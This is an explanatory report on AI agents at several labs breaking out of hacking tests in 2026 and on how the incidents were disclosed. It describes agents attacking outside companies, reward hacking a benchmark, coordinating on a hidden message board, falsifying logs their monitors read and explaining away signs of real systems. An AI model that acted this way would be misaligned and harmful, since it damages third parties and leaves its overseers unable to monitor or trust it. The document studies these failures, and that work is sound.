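# Public disclosure of containment failures at AI labs, its value as evidence and its reputational cost

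## What is a containment failure, and who gets told about one?

During 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that AI models under test had got into the computer systems of outside organisations. The models had been working on exercises set by the labs (the companies that develop the most capable models) or their contractors, and nobody had meant them to attack these organisations. Google was the fourth to acknowledge this, in September. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, noted that it had been one of the few labs that had not yet disclosed a security lapse. Some of these events became known because a lab published an account, and others because a victim, a newspaper or a government disclosed them first.

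The models were running as AI agents, which Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) define in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* as AI systems that accomplish tasks by interacting autonomously with the world. An agent is usually a language model plus some tools, such as a browser or a command line, and the code that passes the model's instructions to the tools and returns the results. It works over many steps, and the model often writes out its reasoning along the way in text known as its chain of thought. Both the log of commands and the chain of thought help explain an incident. The log shows what the agent did, and the chain of thought gives some indication of why, although models can learn to keep incriminating reasoning out of it. Both records normally stay with whoever was running the agent.

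### Testing for hacking ability

Labs test whether their models can hack to learn, before release, what a model could do in the wrong hands and which safeguards it needs. A common format is the capture-the-flag challenge, which Anthropic explained in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The testers give the model a fictional scenario and tell it that a piece of secret information, the flag, is on another machine on the network. The model has to break in and retrieve it by any method it can find. Anthropic began with a set of 40 such challenges in February 2025 and has added harder tests since. Each attempt is an evaluation run, which Fortune (2026) describes as a single session of a model working on a task in a controlled environment while the testers log its actions.

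That controlled environment is called a sandbox, and it is meant to keep an AI agent away from the internet and from other systems. OpenAI described its own sandbox in its August 2026 technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Each run had a separate container with a command line, a browser and the means to install software, and OpenAI controlled the container's network connections separately. Some tasks were supposed to run without any internet access, while others needed limited browsing, or software packages that the agent was supposed to fetch from a copy OpenAI kept in-house. A sandbox of this kind allows some supervised access to systems outside it, because an agent with no software and no data can't do much that is worth measuring.

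Testers also switch off some of the protections that ship with the public product, mainly classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests or actions. OpenAI ran its hacking test without classifiers to estimate the most that its models could do, since a score obtained with them on would partly measure the classifiers. Anthropic did the same but kept the safety training built into its models. The sandbox therefore has to provide protection that several safeguards share in a released product. Anthropic acknowledged that such testing "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

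### What counts as a containment failure

A containment failure is an event in which an AI agent acts on systems that its environment was meant to keep out of reach, however it got to them. OpenAI's agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet before they broke into Hugging Face, whereas Anthropic's found a connection that nobody had realised was open. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular, the testing firm involved in the Anthropic case and in similar ones at other labs, objected to the usual headline, insisting that this "wasn't a 'sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action'". That is a fair point about how much skill the models showed, but real companies were still within reach of an agent that should have had access only to fictional ones.

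Two other cases from 2026 are borderline. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models in Britain, found that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* stressed that no model had escaped its sandbox, because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. In the other case, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in Australia when a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, refused it certain information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent then found a way round the portal's blocks. OpenAI had intended the agent to use the web, and the barrier that failed belonged to the Australian government. Strictly, neither event is a containment failure, but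 both raise the same questions about who should be told, and they include some of the most serious behaviour that testers have reported.

Misuse by people differs from a containment failure, even when the tools are the same. In September 2026 Google's threat intelligence group described an attacker, probably after money, who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then assembled a set of AI agents to harvest credentials. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). A person chose that goal, whereas in a containment failure the people in charge of the agent want it to stay where it is. The victim may be unable to tell the two apart. When Hugging Face announced its break-in in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it wrote of an "attacker" and did not know which model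 was behind the agents or that they had come out of a lab's own test.

A containment failure also differs from a conventional data breach, in which an intruder gets into an organisation's systems and that organisation has to explain what it lost. A containment failure involves at least two organisations, and the lab where it started may have lost nothing of value. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. The evidence is also split between the lab and the victim, so neither can write a complete account alone. The victim can see what reached its servers, and the lab has the agent's logs, its chain of thought and the task it was working on.

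Another category is the misalignment incident, in which a model acts against its developer's intent, with or without a security breach. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent that breached no security, but whose chain of thought showed it planning to cheat on a programming evaluation by skipping the tests of its code. The categories can overlap, and labs have classified their own cases differently. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called its models' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because the models had been told they were in a simulation. Google does not regard its case as misalignment either, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. These are the labs' own verdicts,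 and a lab has some interest in the outcome because misalignment is a fault in the product it sells, whereas an open network connection is a fault an engineer can quickly close.

### Harm and near misses

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use "incident" for both harm events, which caused real harm, and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Theirs is a working definition, since they found no agreed one as of July 2025. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), by contrast, reserves "incident" for events that lead to harm and uses "hazard" for those that plausibly could.

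A near miss can happen whether or not containment holds. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent in training had a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through the in-house software service but failed, so containment held. In September, another OpenAI agent in training escaped through a gap in a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet connection and sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot. One was "What is the capital of France", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. OpenAI reported no break-in, although containment had failed.

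Near misses are especially hard for outsiders to learn about, because there is usually no victim to report them. OpenAI described the 8 May attempt only in August, after the Hugging Face break-in led it to review its records. It conceded that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

Whether a lab discloses a failure can also depend on what it counts as harm. Third-party harm means damage to someone who is neither the lab nor its user, or unauthorised access to their systems. Google's model caused harm by that standard when it entered the systems of three companies. Google said that the break-ins did not warrant public disclosure because they had done no harm, and it compared them to a "bug bounty" programme, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws, according to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). The comparison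 is strained because a company that runs a bug bounty has invited the attempt.

### Victims, authorities and the public

A lab that discovers a containment failure can tell three audiences, and each can do something different with the information.

Victim notification means telling the affected organisation privately. The victim can then change its passwords, close the weak point, work out what the agent saw or took, and warn its own customers. It may have no other way of finding out. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's case, the two that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. Labs have good reason to notify victims first and in confidence, because anyone can exploit a published weakness until somebody fixes it. AISI told GitHub, the software platform that its agents had used, before it told the public, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind.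 A victim can't learn from such a notice whether it was the only one unless the lab chooses to say so.

A regulatory report goes to a public authority and is often confidential. The authority can investigate, warn other likely targets and compare reports from several labs. If it can also punish, a company that expects a fine has a reason not to volunteer information. Wei and Heim distinguish reporting systems meant for learning from those meant for accountability, and find that systems combining both are rare in practice for this reason.

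The Medicare case shows how long it can take for the public to hear about a failure. OpenAI says it learned of the June intrusion in August, during a wider review of its agents' activity. It told the Australian authorities on 10 September. Services Australia, which administers Medicare payments, referred the matter to the national cyber security centre on 15 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. The public learned of it about nine days later. By then, forensic investigators had to establish what an agent had done three months earlier, when it opened non-public files on the portal and wrote its own files to an internal server. The government and OpenAI both say they have found no evidence of access to patients' records.

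A public account is a published description that anyone can read and check. Its readers include security staff at organisations that might be affected next, rival labs with similar sandboxes, academic researchers, customers and legislators. They can look for the same fault in their own systems, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's announcement, and they can publicly dispute the lab's interpretation, which a victim or regulator bound by confidentiality may be unable to do. Both depend on how much detail the lab publishes. Ezell and colleagues argue that processes that rely on public information are poorly suited to finding causes, because they leave out sensitive material such as chains of thought.

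A lab may tell some audiences about a containment failure and not others. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*, Google informed the three companies, and a spokesperson said it had also notified authorities. Google published nothing until a newspaper asked.

### How incidents become public

Incidents reached the public in 2026 by at least five routes:

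- The lab volunteers it, as Anthropic did in July with the three incidents it had found in its own records.
- The victim reports it, as Hugging Face did on 16 July, five days before OpenAI identified its own models as the source.
- Outsiders find it, as happened with an incident on a wiki.
- The press forces confirmation, as the *Wall Street Journal* did with Google in September.
- A government body publishes it, as AISI did with its own test; the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed the Medicare intrusion in the same month as Google's confirmation, as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported.

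How an incident becomes public affects what people learn at first. A lab that volunteers an incident can draw on its logs, but it also chooses which parts of them to show. A victim may be able to describe the damage in detail but not name the source. Answers to reporters' questions tend to be short. A head of government at a press conference is explaining a political problem as much as a technical one. Later accounts, if there are any, can fill the gaps.

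### Two claims to test

A common argument for publishing is that detailed public accounts improve security analysis. OpenAI (2026) made a version of this argument on 21 July, when it said it was sharing preliminary findings to help defenders understand what had happened. The claim is plausible, but an intention to help defenders does not show that publishing helps them. Better evidence would be cases in which readers found a flaw, corrected an error or changed a practice because of details a private notice would have left out.

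The other claim is that publishing such accounts damages a lab's reputation, which would explain why a lab might prefer to say little. This is harder to test, because a lab whose agent has broken into someone else's systems may lose trust whoever reveals it. The harm from disclosure is only the extra loss, compared with what the lab would have suffered if the facts had come out some other way, or never. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, an entry in its incident monitor with AI-generated classifications, lists reputational harm among the effects of that break-in but doesn't separate harm caused by the break-in from harm caused by disclosing it. Silence can also damage a lab's reputation. When Albanese spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the Medicare portal, he complained in particular about how long the company had taken to tell his government.

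## What did the public accounts of the Hugging Face breach teach outsiders?

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented containment failure so far. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, the machines that run its live service. Over the next six weeks, Hugging Face published two accounts of the break-in, OpenAI published three and outside investigators published one. Most of these accounts came out one at a time, so we can check what readers could know before and after each one.

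### An attack without a known attacker

Hugging Face published the first account on 16 July. It reported that an intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that its services used. It had found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and it had informed law enforcement. It concluded from more than 17,000 logged events that a system of AI agents had run the whole operation. It considered two possibilities for the model behind the agents, either a commercial model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or a freely downloadable one with no restrictions. Both possibilities, which implied that a person wanted to break in, turned out to be wrong.

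Press coverage described the breach in the same way. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented it as one of the first documented cyberattacks driven by an AI agent and a shift from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations. That reading was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but a security team that acted on it would have prepared for criminals and not for accidents at AI labs.

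Even so, the first notice gave advice that readers could use without knowing who was responsible. It told users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. It also explained that Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that it could run on its own hardware, and advised other organisations to have such a model ready before an incident.

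In its post of 21 July, OpenAI named its own models as the source of the breach. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* explained that the models had been taking a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a specific software flaw to turn into a working attack. Readers now knew that the breach had come from a safety test at a lab, but little about how the agents had left their sandbox. A week later, in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) was still waiting for OpenAI to explain this.

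By then at least the name of the faulty product was public. It was Artifactory, the JFrog server program that ran OpenAI's in-house software service. Willison pointed to release notes in which JFrog listed eight flaws and credited OpenAI. Other companies that run Artifactory could install the update, which is a security benefit. But that benefit doesn't depend on a detailed public account, because software makers routinely publish fixes without explaining how the flaws were found.

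### The victim's reconstruction

Hugging Face published its forensic account on 27 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes a passage that gives the account's scope as about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, which Hugging Face sorted into about 6,280 clusters. The agents spent roughly two and a half days inside the company's infrastructure. More than two-fifths of the actions took place on 11 July.

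The account starts two days before the agents first got into Hugging Face because the company had recovered the agents' own logs from a code sandbox they had used. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing provider, had left the sandbox open to anyone on the internet. Modal's chief technology officer told Reuters that Modal's own platform had not been compromised, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog.

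In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach thought that Hugging Face was right to limit its claims on 16 July, when it was still assessing the effects on customers. He also warned against reading too much into reassuring findings. The intruder might have been able to alter something even though no unauthorised software package went out. OpenAI's August report supported his warning. The agents had modified one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and submitted the change as a draft, which never reached a release. Hugging Face's original statement that its published software was clean remained correct, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the agents had not reached the code at all.

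OpenAI's report also describes the damage more fully. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one program on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. That figure is especially useful to companies that check their security alerts once a day, because an attack this fast could run its course between checks.

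### The warnings inside OpenAI

In a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, OpenAI described what had happened on its side before the agents got out. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, used the video to list the events in order. In early May, two months before the breach, agents in training started leaving each other notes on an Artifactory server, and the notes grew into an unsanctioned message board. On 26 May agents used the server to reach the internet. On 11 June OpenAI began training an experimental "highly persistent" model, which could read what earlier models had left on the board. Agents took administrative control of the server on 26 June, and on 4 July their activity overloaded it and caused an outage.

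The talk also revealed that OpenAI had discovered its own role through a private exchange with Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials its investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because an intruder had used them. OpenAI had read the public notice at most four days earlier, but had responded only as a customer, asking whether its own data was safe.

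The technical report of 26 August added an account of what OpenAI's staff had noticed along the way, which is missing from Willison's timeline of the talk. According to OpenAI, around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of internet access that the rules did not allow. The report does not say what the team did about it.

On 27 June, the day after agents had gained administrative control, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program probes a network for open connections. The staff who investigated traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run, and the break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later.

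The last warning came on 5 July, when staff were dealing with the outage. The talk had already disclosed the outage, but the report adds that staff found an unauthorised user account and added programs that could run commands, which meant that the agents had controlled the server as administrators. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the route the agents had used, and told JFrog about the flaw. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server had come online, agents were on the public internet again.

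OpenAI's on-call staff identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it in early July. The company therefore had the information it needed before it restarted the tests, but that information had not reached those leaders.

These warnings are more useful to a defender than the details of the break-in. Hugging Face closed the flaws that let the agents in, and the next agents will look for different ones. But a network scan and an overloaded package server are ordinary events that another lab could find in its own logs today. Before August, that lab's engineers would have had little reason to suspect that agents were cooperating through the server.

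Outsiders can also learn from the decision of 27 June, because OpenAI has since reversed the default. After a serious alert, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Any lab could adopt that rule without knowing how the agents got into Hugging Face.

Ignoring the early signs may also have made the later behaviour more likely. The experimental model that drove the attack was trained while the message board and the internet route were open. OpenAI later reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as passing on data they were not supposed to share, had risen sharply. OpenAI thinks this made it more natural for the model to turn Artifactory into a message board during the test. If so, the team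 that noticed the board in May had seen a model learning this behaviour while OpenAI could still have intervened.

Hugging Face would also have benefited from an earlier warning. On 26 May, agents found six of its users' credentials exposed online and used them to create a repository and set up a relay to the internet on its platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July breach. But with a warning, Hugging Face would have known that a lab's agents were using its users' credentials, and OpenAI's report records no contact with the company about the May incident before July.

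OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads the agents' chains of thought, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for, and no outsider has tested it.

### Six days with the agents' records

On the same day as the technical report, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, published an independent review. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, recalled that their investigation had started a week before the Black Hat talk. OpenAI had therefore let them investigate while much of the story was not yet public.

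In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment, although they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, covering which models were involved, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, and whether they cooperated or concealed their actions. OpenAI added the last question, which was whether the benchmark itself had contributed.

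The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. OpenAI's own report includes none of these counts. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which one did.

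They also found that a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July, but they could not discover why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day, when the attack had already lost most of its momentum. The public accounts therefore don't establish whether Hugging Face's defences worked.

OpenAI restricted the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later, and the investigators saw only one from before OpenAI wiped the server on 6 July. A summary that Greenblatt (2026) posted the next day under the same title gives the period OpenAI defined as 7 to 13 July. Both periods exclude the weeks in May when the message board first appeared, and 19 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

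The evidence improved a great deal between visits. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts that its staff had selected, and then about 200 more. When the investigators tried to trace messages about the attack back to their authors, most led to agents whose transcripts they didn't have. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the set covered about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, found by searching for every agent that had used the main board. The investigators drew a fresh sample of 100 messages, matched 93 to the exact action that had produced them, and believed they had identified the agent behind six more.

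Wijk and colleagues learned only on their last visit that agents had falsified some of the records of their own commands. If the review had ended after the planned two days, it would have been just as independent but would have missed this. To its credit, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them better data each time. If it had chosen not to, the report would have been based on the transcripts OpenAI's staff had picked.

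Another weakness is that three people could not read this much material in six days. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had used a misleading description to disguise a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. The counts based on simple text searches and traced messages are more reliable than the judgements about what agents intended.

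### Who acted, and why

The review found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the experimental model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, although the investigators could not exclude a small contribution from other models. This agrees with OpenAI's account, so readers no longer have to rely on the company alone for this information.

The agents' motive is harder to establish, because Hugging Face had to infer it from the traces they left behind. In a passage quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company concluded that the agents suspected it of hosting the benchmark's models, datasets and reference solutions. It therefore regarded the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test.

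OpenAI agrees that the agents were cheating and says that they were looking for solutions online. It calls this reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the task as its designers intended. The agents had little alternative to cheating on many of the tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

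Wijk and colleagues conclude instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information about how an automated scorer would check their work, for example in records of earlier test runs. Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how the test generated the flags they had to capture, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But they lacked a way to make a stolen answer look honestly earned. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts to see whether they had obtained the flag by the intended method.

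The agents expected the scorer to run a check that OpenAI had not implemented. According to the review, they could therefore have received full marks by submitting the flags they had already worked out. If that is right, they had no need to break into another company to get around the check.

The order of events supports the review's explanation, since an agent that already has the answer has little reason to steal it. The statistical evidence is weaker. GPT-5.6 Sol examined the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and noted every motive it could find. It recorded an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and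 they acknowledge that an agent might want old records for either purpose. Some agents had no clear plan. The first one to run commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that other agents' hidden logs might contain something new.

All three accounts therefore agree that the agents wanted to cheat, but they differ over what the agents expected to gain from Hugging Face. If agents break in to steal answers, test designers can reduce the risk by keeping solutions offline, and companies that host solutions can tell they are likely targets. But if agents want to learn how a test is scored, any organisation that might hold records of an earlier test could become a target, and removing the answers would not protect it.

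Under either explanation, impossible tasks made matters worse. The review cites an estimate by the ExploitGym team that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way, but OpenAI's 198 unsolved tasks are only 22% of the total. Neither report points out that, if both figures are right, models had obtained correct answers to some tasks that had no legitimate solution, and OpenAI may have been counting some successful cheating as skill.

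Many agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task and carried on, which OpenAI attributes to training. In one training task, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to copy it and was rewarded. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating increased over the training runs that led to the experimental model. The explanation is plausible and unusually frank, but it rests on OpenAI's evidence alone. The investigators had agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, and they could not test the experimental model because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident.

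### What OpenAI left out

The technical report is long and detailed, and on several points it is unflattering to the company that wrote it. Some of the information that an outsider would most want is still missing from it and from the review:

- **The decisions about the early warnings.** OpenAI does not explain why on-call staff let the run of 27 June continue, or whether anyone passed on what the team saw in May. It is still reviewing how it responds to incidents of this kind.
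- **The number of agents in the test.** The review mentions "tens of thousands", and OpenAI withheld more precise figures as intellectual property. Readers know that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face but can't calculate how common such behaviour was.
- **The experimental model's background.** OpenAI removed some of the context about how it had trained and used the model.
- **Most of the agents' own words.** The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators had to paraphrase others.
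- **One of the organisations involved.** OpenAI refers only to "Organization 1", a storage service where agents used a customer's account to keep stolen credentials and attack tools.

Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the redactions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The terms still gave the company a good deal of influence, since it could delete any non-public information and it commented on drafts. To their credit, the investigators also disclose that worry about discouraging labs from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their editing decisions. They stand by their findings, but investigators who depend on a company's goodwill have a reason to be gentle with it.

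METR had asked for a fuller investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would work. It accepts that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower review can give the public the basic facts sooner. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted labs to grant the kind of access that air-crash investigators have, by law if necessary.

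The two reports of 26 August also appear to contradict each other on whether agents altered the logs used to monitor them. OpenAI writes that agents tried to manipulate the record of their commands, but that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The investigators' review found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had falsified part of that record. The falsifications were small and obvious tests, and OpenAI may have been referring to a different set of logs. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not raise the discrepancy. This matters because OpenAI now plans to rely heavily on monitoring what its agents think and do, and outsiders can't tell from either report how far an agent could alter the evidence.

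## How did one lab's disclosure expose failures at others?

OpenAI's post of 21 July gave few technical details, but every other lab could learn from it that agents taking a hacking test had broken into a real company. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records and found three break-ins that nobody had noticed. Meta and Google later confirmed similar cases. All of them happened in test environments that Irregular, an outside company, had built. News of the fault spread through both public posts and private messages, so working out how much of the discovery was due to publication takes some care.

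### Anthropic's search

Anthropic started its review on 23 July to find runs in which its model, Claude, had reached the internet from a sandbox that should have been sealed. It found suspicious transcripts on the first day and stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents. It told Irregular and tried to reach the three organisations on 27 July, and it published its account on 30 July. The search covered 141,006 runs in which, as far as Anthropic then knew, Claude could have had internet access. Six of those runs ended in a break-in, four of them at the same organisation.

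The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that neither Anthropic nor the two victims it managed to reach had noticed the incidents until that week. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in the transcripts for about three months.

Anthropic considered the four runs at one organisation the most harmful. In those runs, Irregular's fictional target company happened to share its name with a real website. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble with the fictional company, it found the real one online and attacked it. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.

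In the second incident, a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, found instructions inside the exercise telling a company's staff to install software that didn't exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package. One was a security company's scanner, which leaked credentials that the model used to get further into that company's systems. In the third incident, an unreleased research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

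In July Anthropic mainly blamed a "harness and operational failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model through a test), because its instructions had told Claude each time that it had no internet access. The newest of the three models had also stopped on its own, which gave Anthropic some "cautious optimism".

### One supplier, four labs

Irregular is a Tel Aviv company that runs simulated attacks to measure how well AI models can hack and withstand attackers. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that it started in 2023 and raised $80 million last year. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all used it, so a single fault in its environment could affect all four competitors.

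On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed its own case involving Irregular, separate from the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI had run the sandbox itself. Hamit (2026) reports in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* that a fictional target again shared its name with a real website, which the model exploited. When Meta's case came out the next day, Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

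The companies describe the fault differently. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular and said it would handle the repairs as if the responsibility were its own. A source told Sabin that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own expectations for tests that normally ran with internet access. That would explain how Anthropic's prompt could rule out internet access when the environment provided it, but the account comes from one unnamed person.

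The labs could have caught the open connection, whoever was responsible for it. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs live, would have helped expose the problem sooner. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company spent the spring tightening its security and moved about 150 product engineers to this and related work, but that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. For most evaluations, Anthropic had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

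Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to confirm before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed and that the challenge has a solution. It has also asked them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". Any lab can easily adopt this wording. The instruction still applies even if a tester leaves a connection open by mistake, which would make the description false.

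### The incident that the first search missed

Anthropic's first count of break-ins was too low. In August, before METR's outside review began, Anthropic staff preparing transcripts for it found a batch from runs with internet access that the July search had missed. Anthropic had used AI agents for that search because it wanted to publish quickly. The batch contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

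In this fourth case, the model had accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. The model tried to end the task because it was now impossible, but a fault in Anthropic's harness made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it explored the network, took administrator control of a third party's machine, changed the machine's settings and read one person's personal information. Closing Irregular's open connection would have protected the victim but would not have fixed the fault that kept the model from stopping.

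Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, see a common pattern in this summer's incidents, in which an agent pursuing a goal finds the permitted route blocked and substitutes its own. The pattern fits at least three of Anthropic's four cases. An experiment on the research model also supports it. The model's target machine had shut down automatically after 24 hours. When Anthropic reran the transcript with an added instruction that let the model end a broken task without penalty, the model ended the task every time within four turns of discovering that the target was gone.

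After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity". Finding the known incidents again is some evidence that the search works, but the quoted wording doesn't rule out milder ones. Anthropic had already reported in August that its models had used various faults in its sandboxes, none of which led to a break-in elsewhere.

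### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

Anthropic based its July explanation on Claude's chain of thought, in which the models often called the internet a simulation. By 31 August the company no longer regarded the incidents as purely operational, and in September it named two faults in the models. The first was biased reasoning, or reading evidence selectively to justify carrying on. The second was recklessness, or being willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

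The most important experiments concerned Mythos 5 and the PyPI package. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results of its actions, one at a time, and the copies classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified signs of the real internet only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. For the rest, it had either called the results simulated or not addressed whether they were real.

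The gap between 79% and 1% may overstate the bias. The researchers gave the fresh copies each result without the earlier context, which included Anthropic's false assurance that there was no internet access. Even a person who trusted that assurance would explain away some odd results. The researchers also put the question directly to the copies, but not to the original model.

The next experiment is harder to explain this way. Anthropic returned to the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, added signs that the internet was real, and repeatedly let the model continue from there. With these signs, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time, much as it did without them. If a mistaken belief had been driving the attack, correcting that belief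 should have made the attack less common.

Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet worked. When Anthropic inserted one, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. Anthropic also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might up to 88% of the time soon after settling on its plan, but almost never by the time it published the package, even though it had seen more evidence that it was on the real internet.

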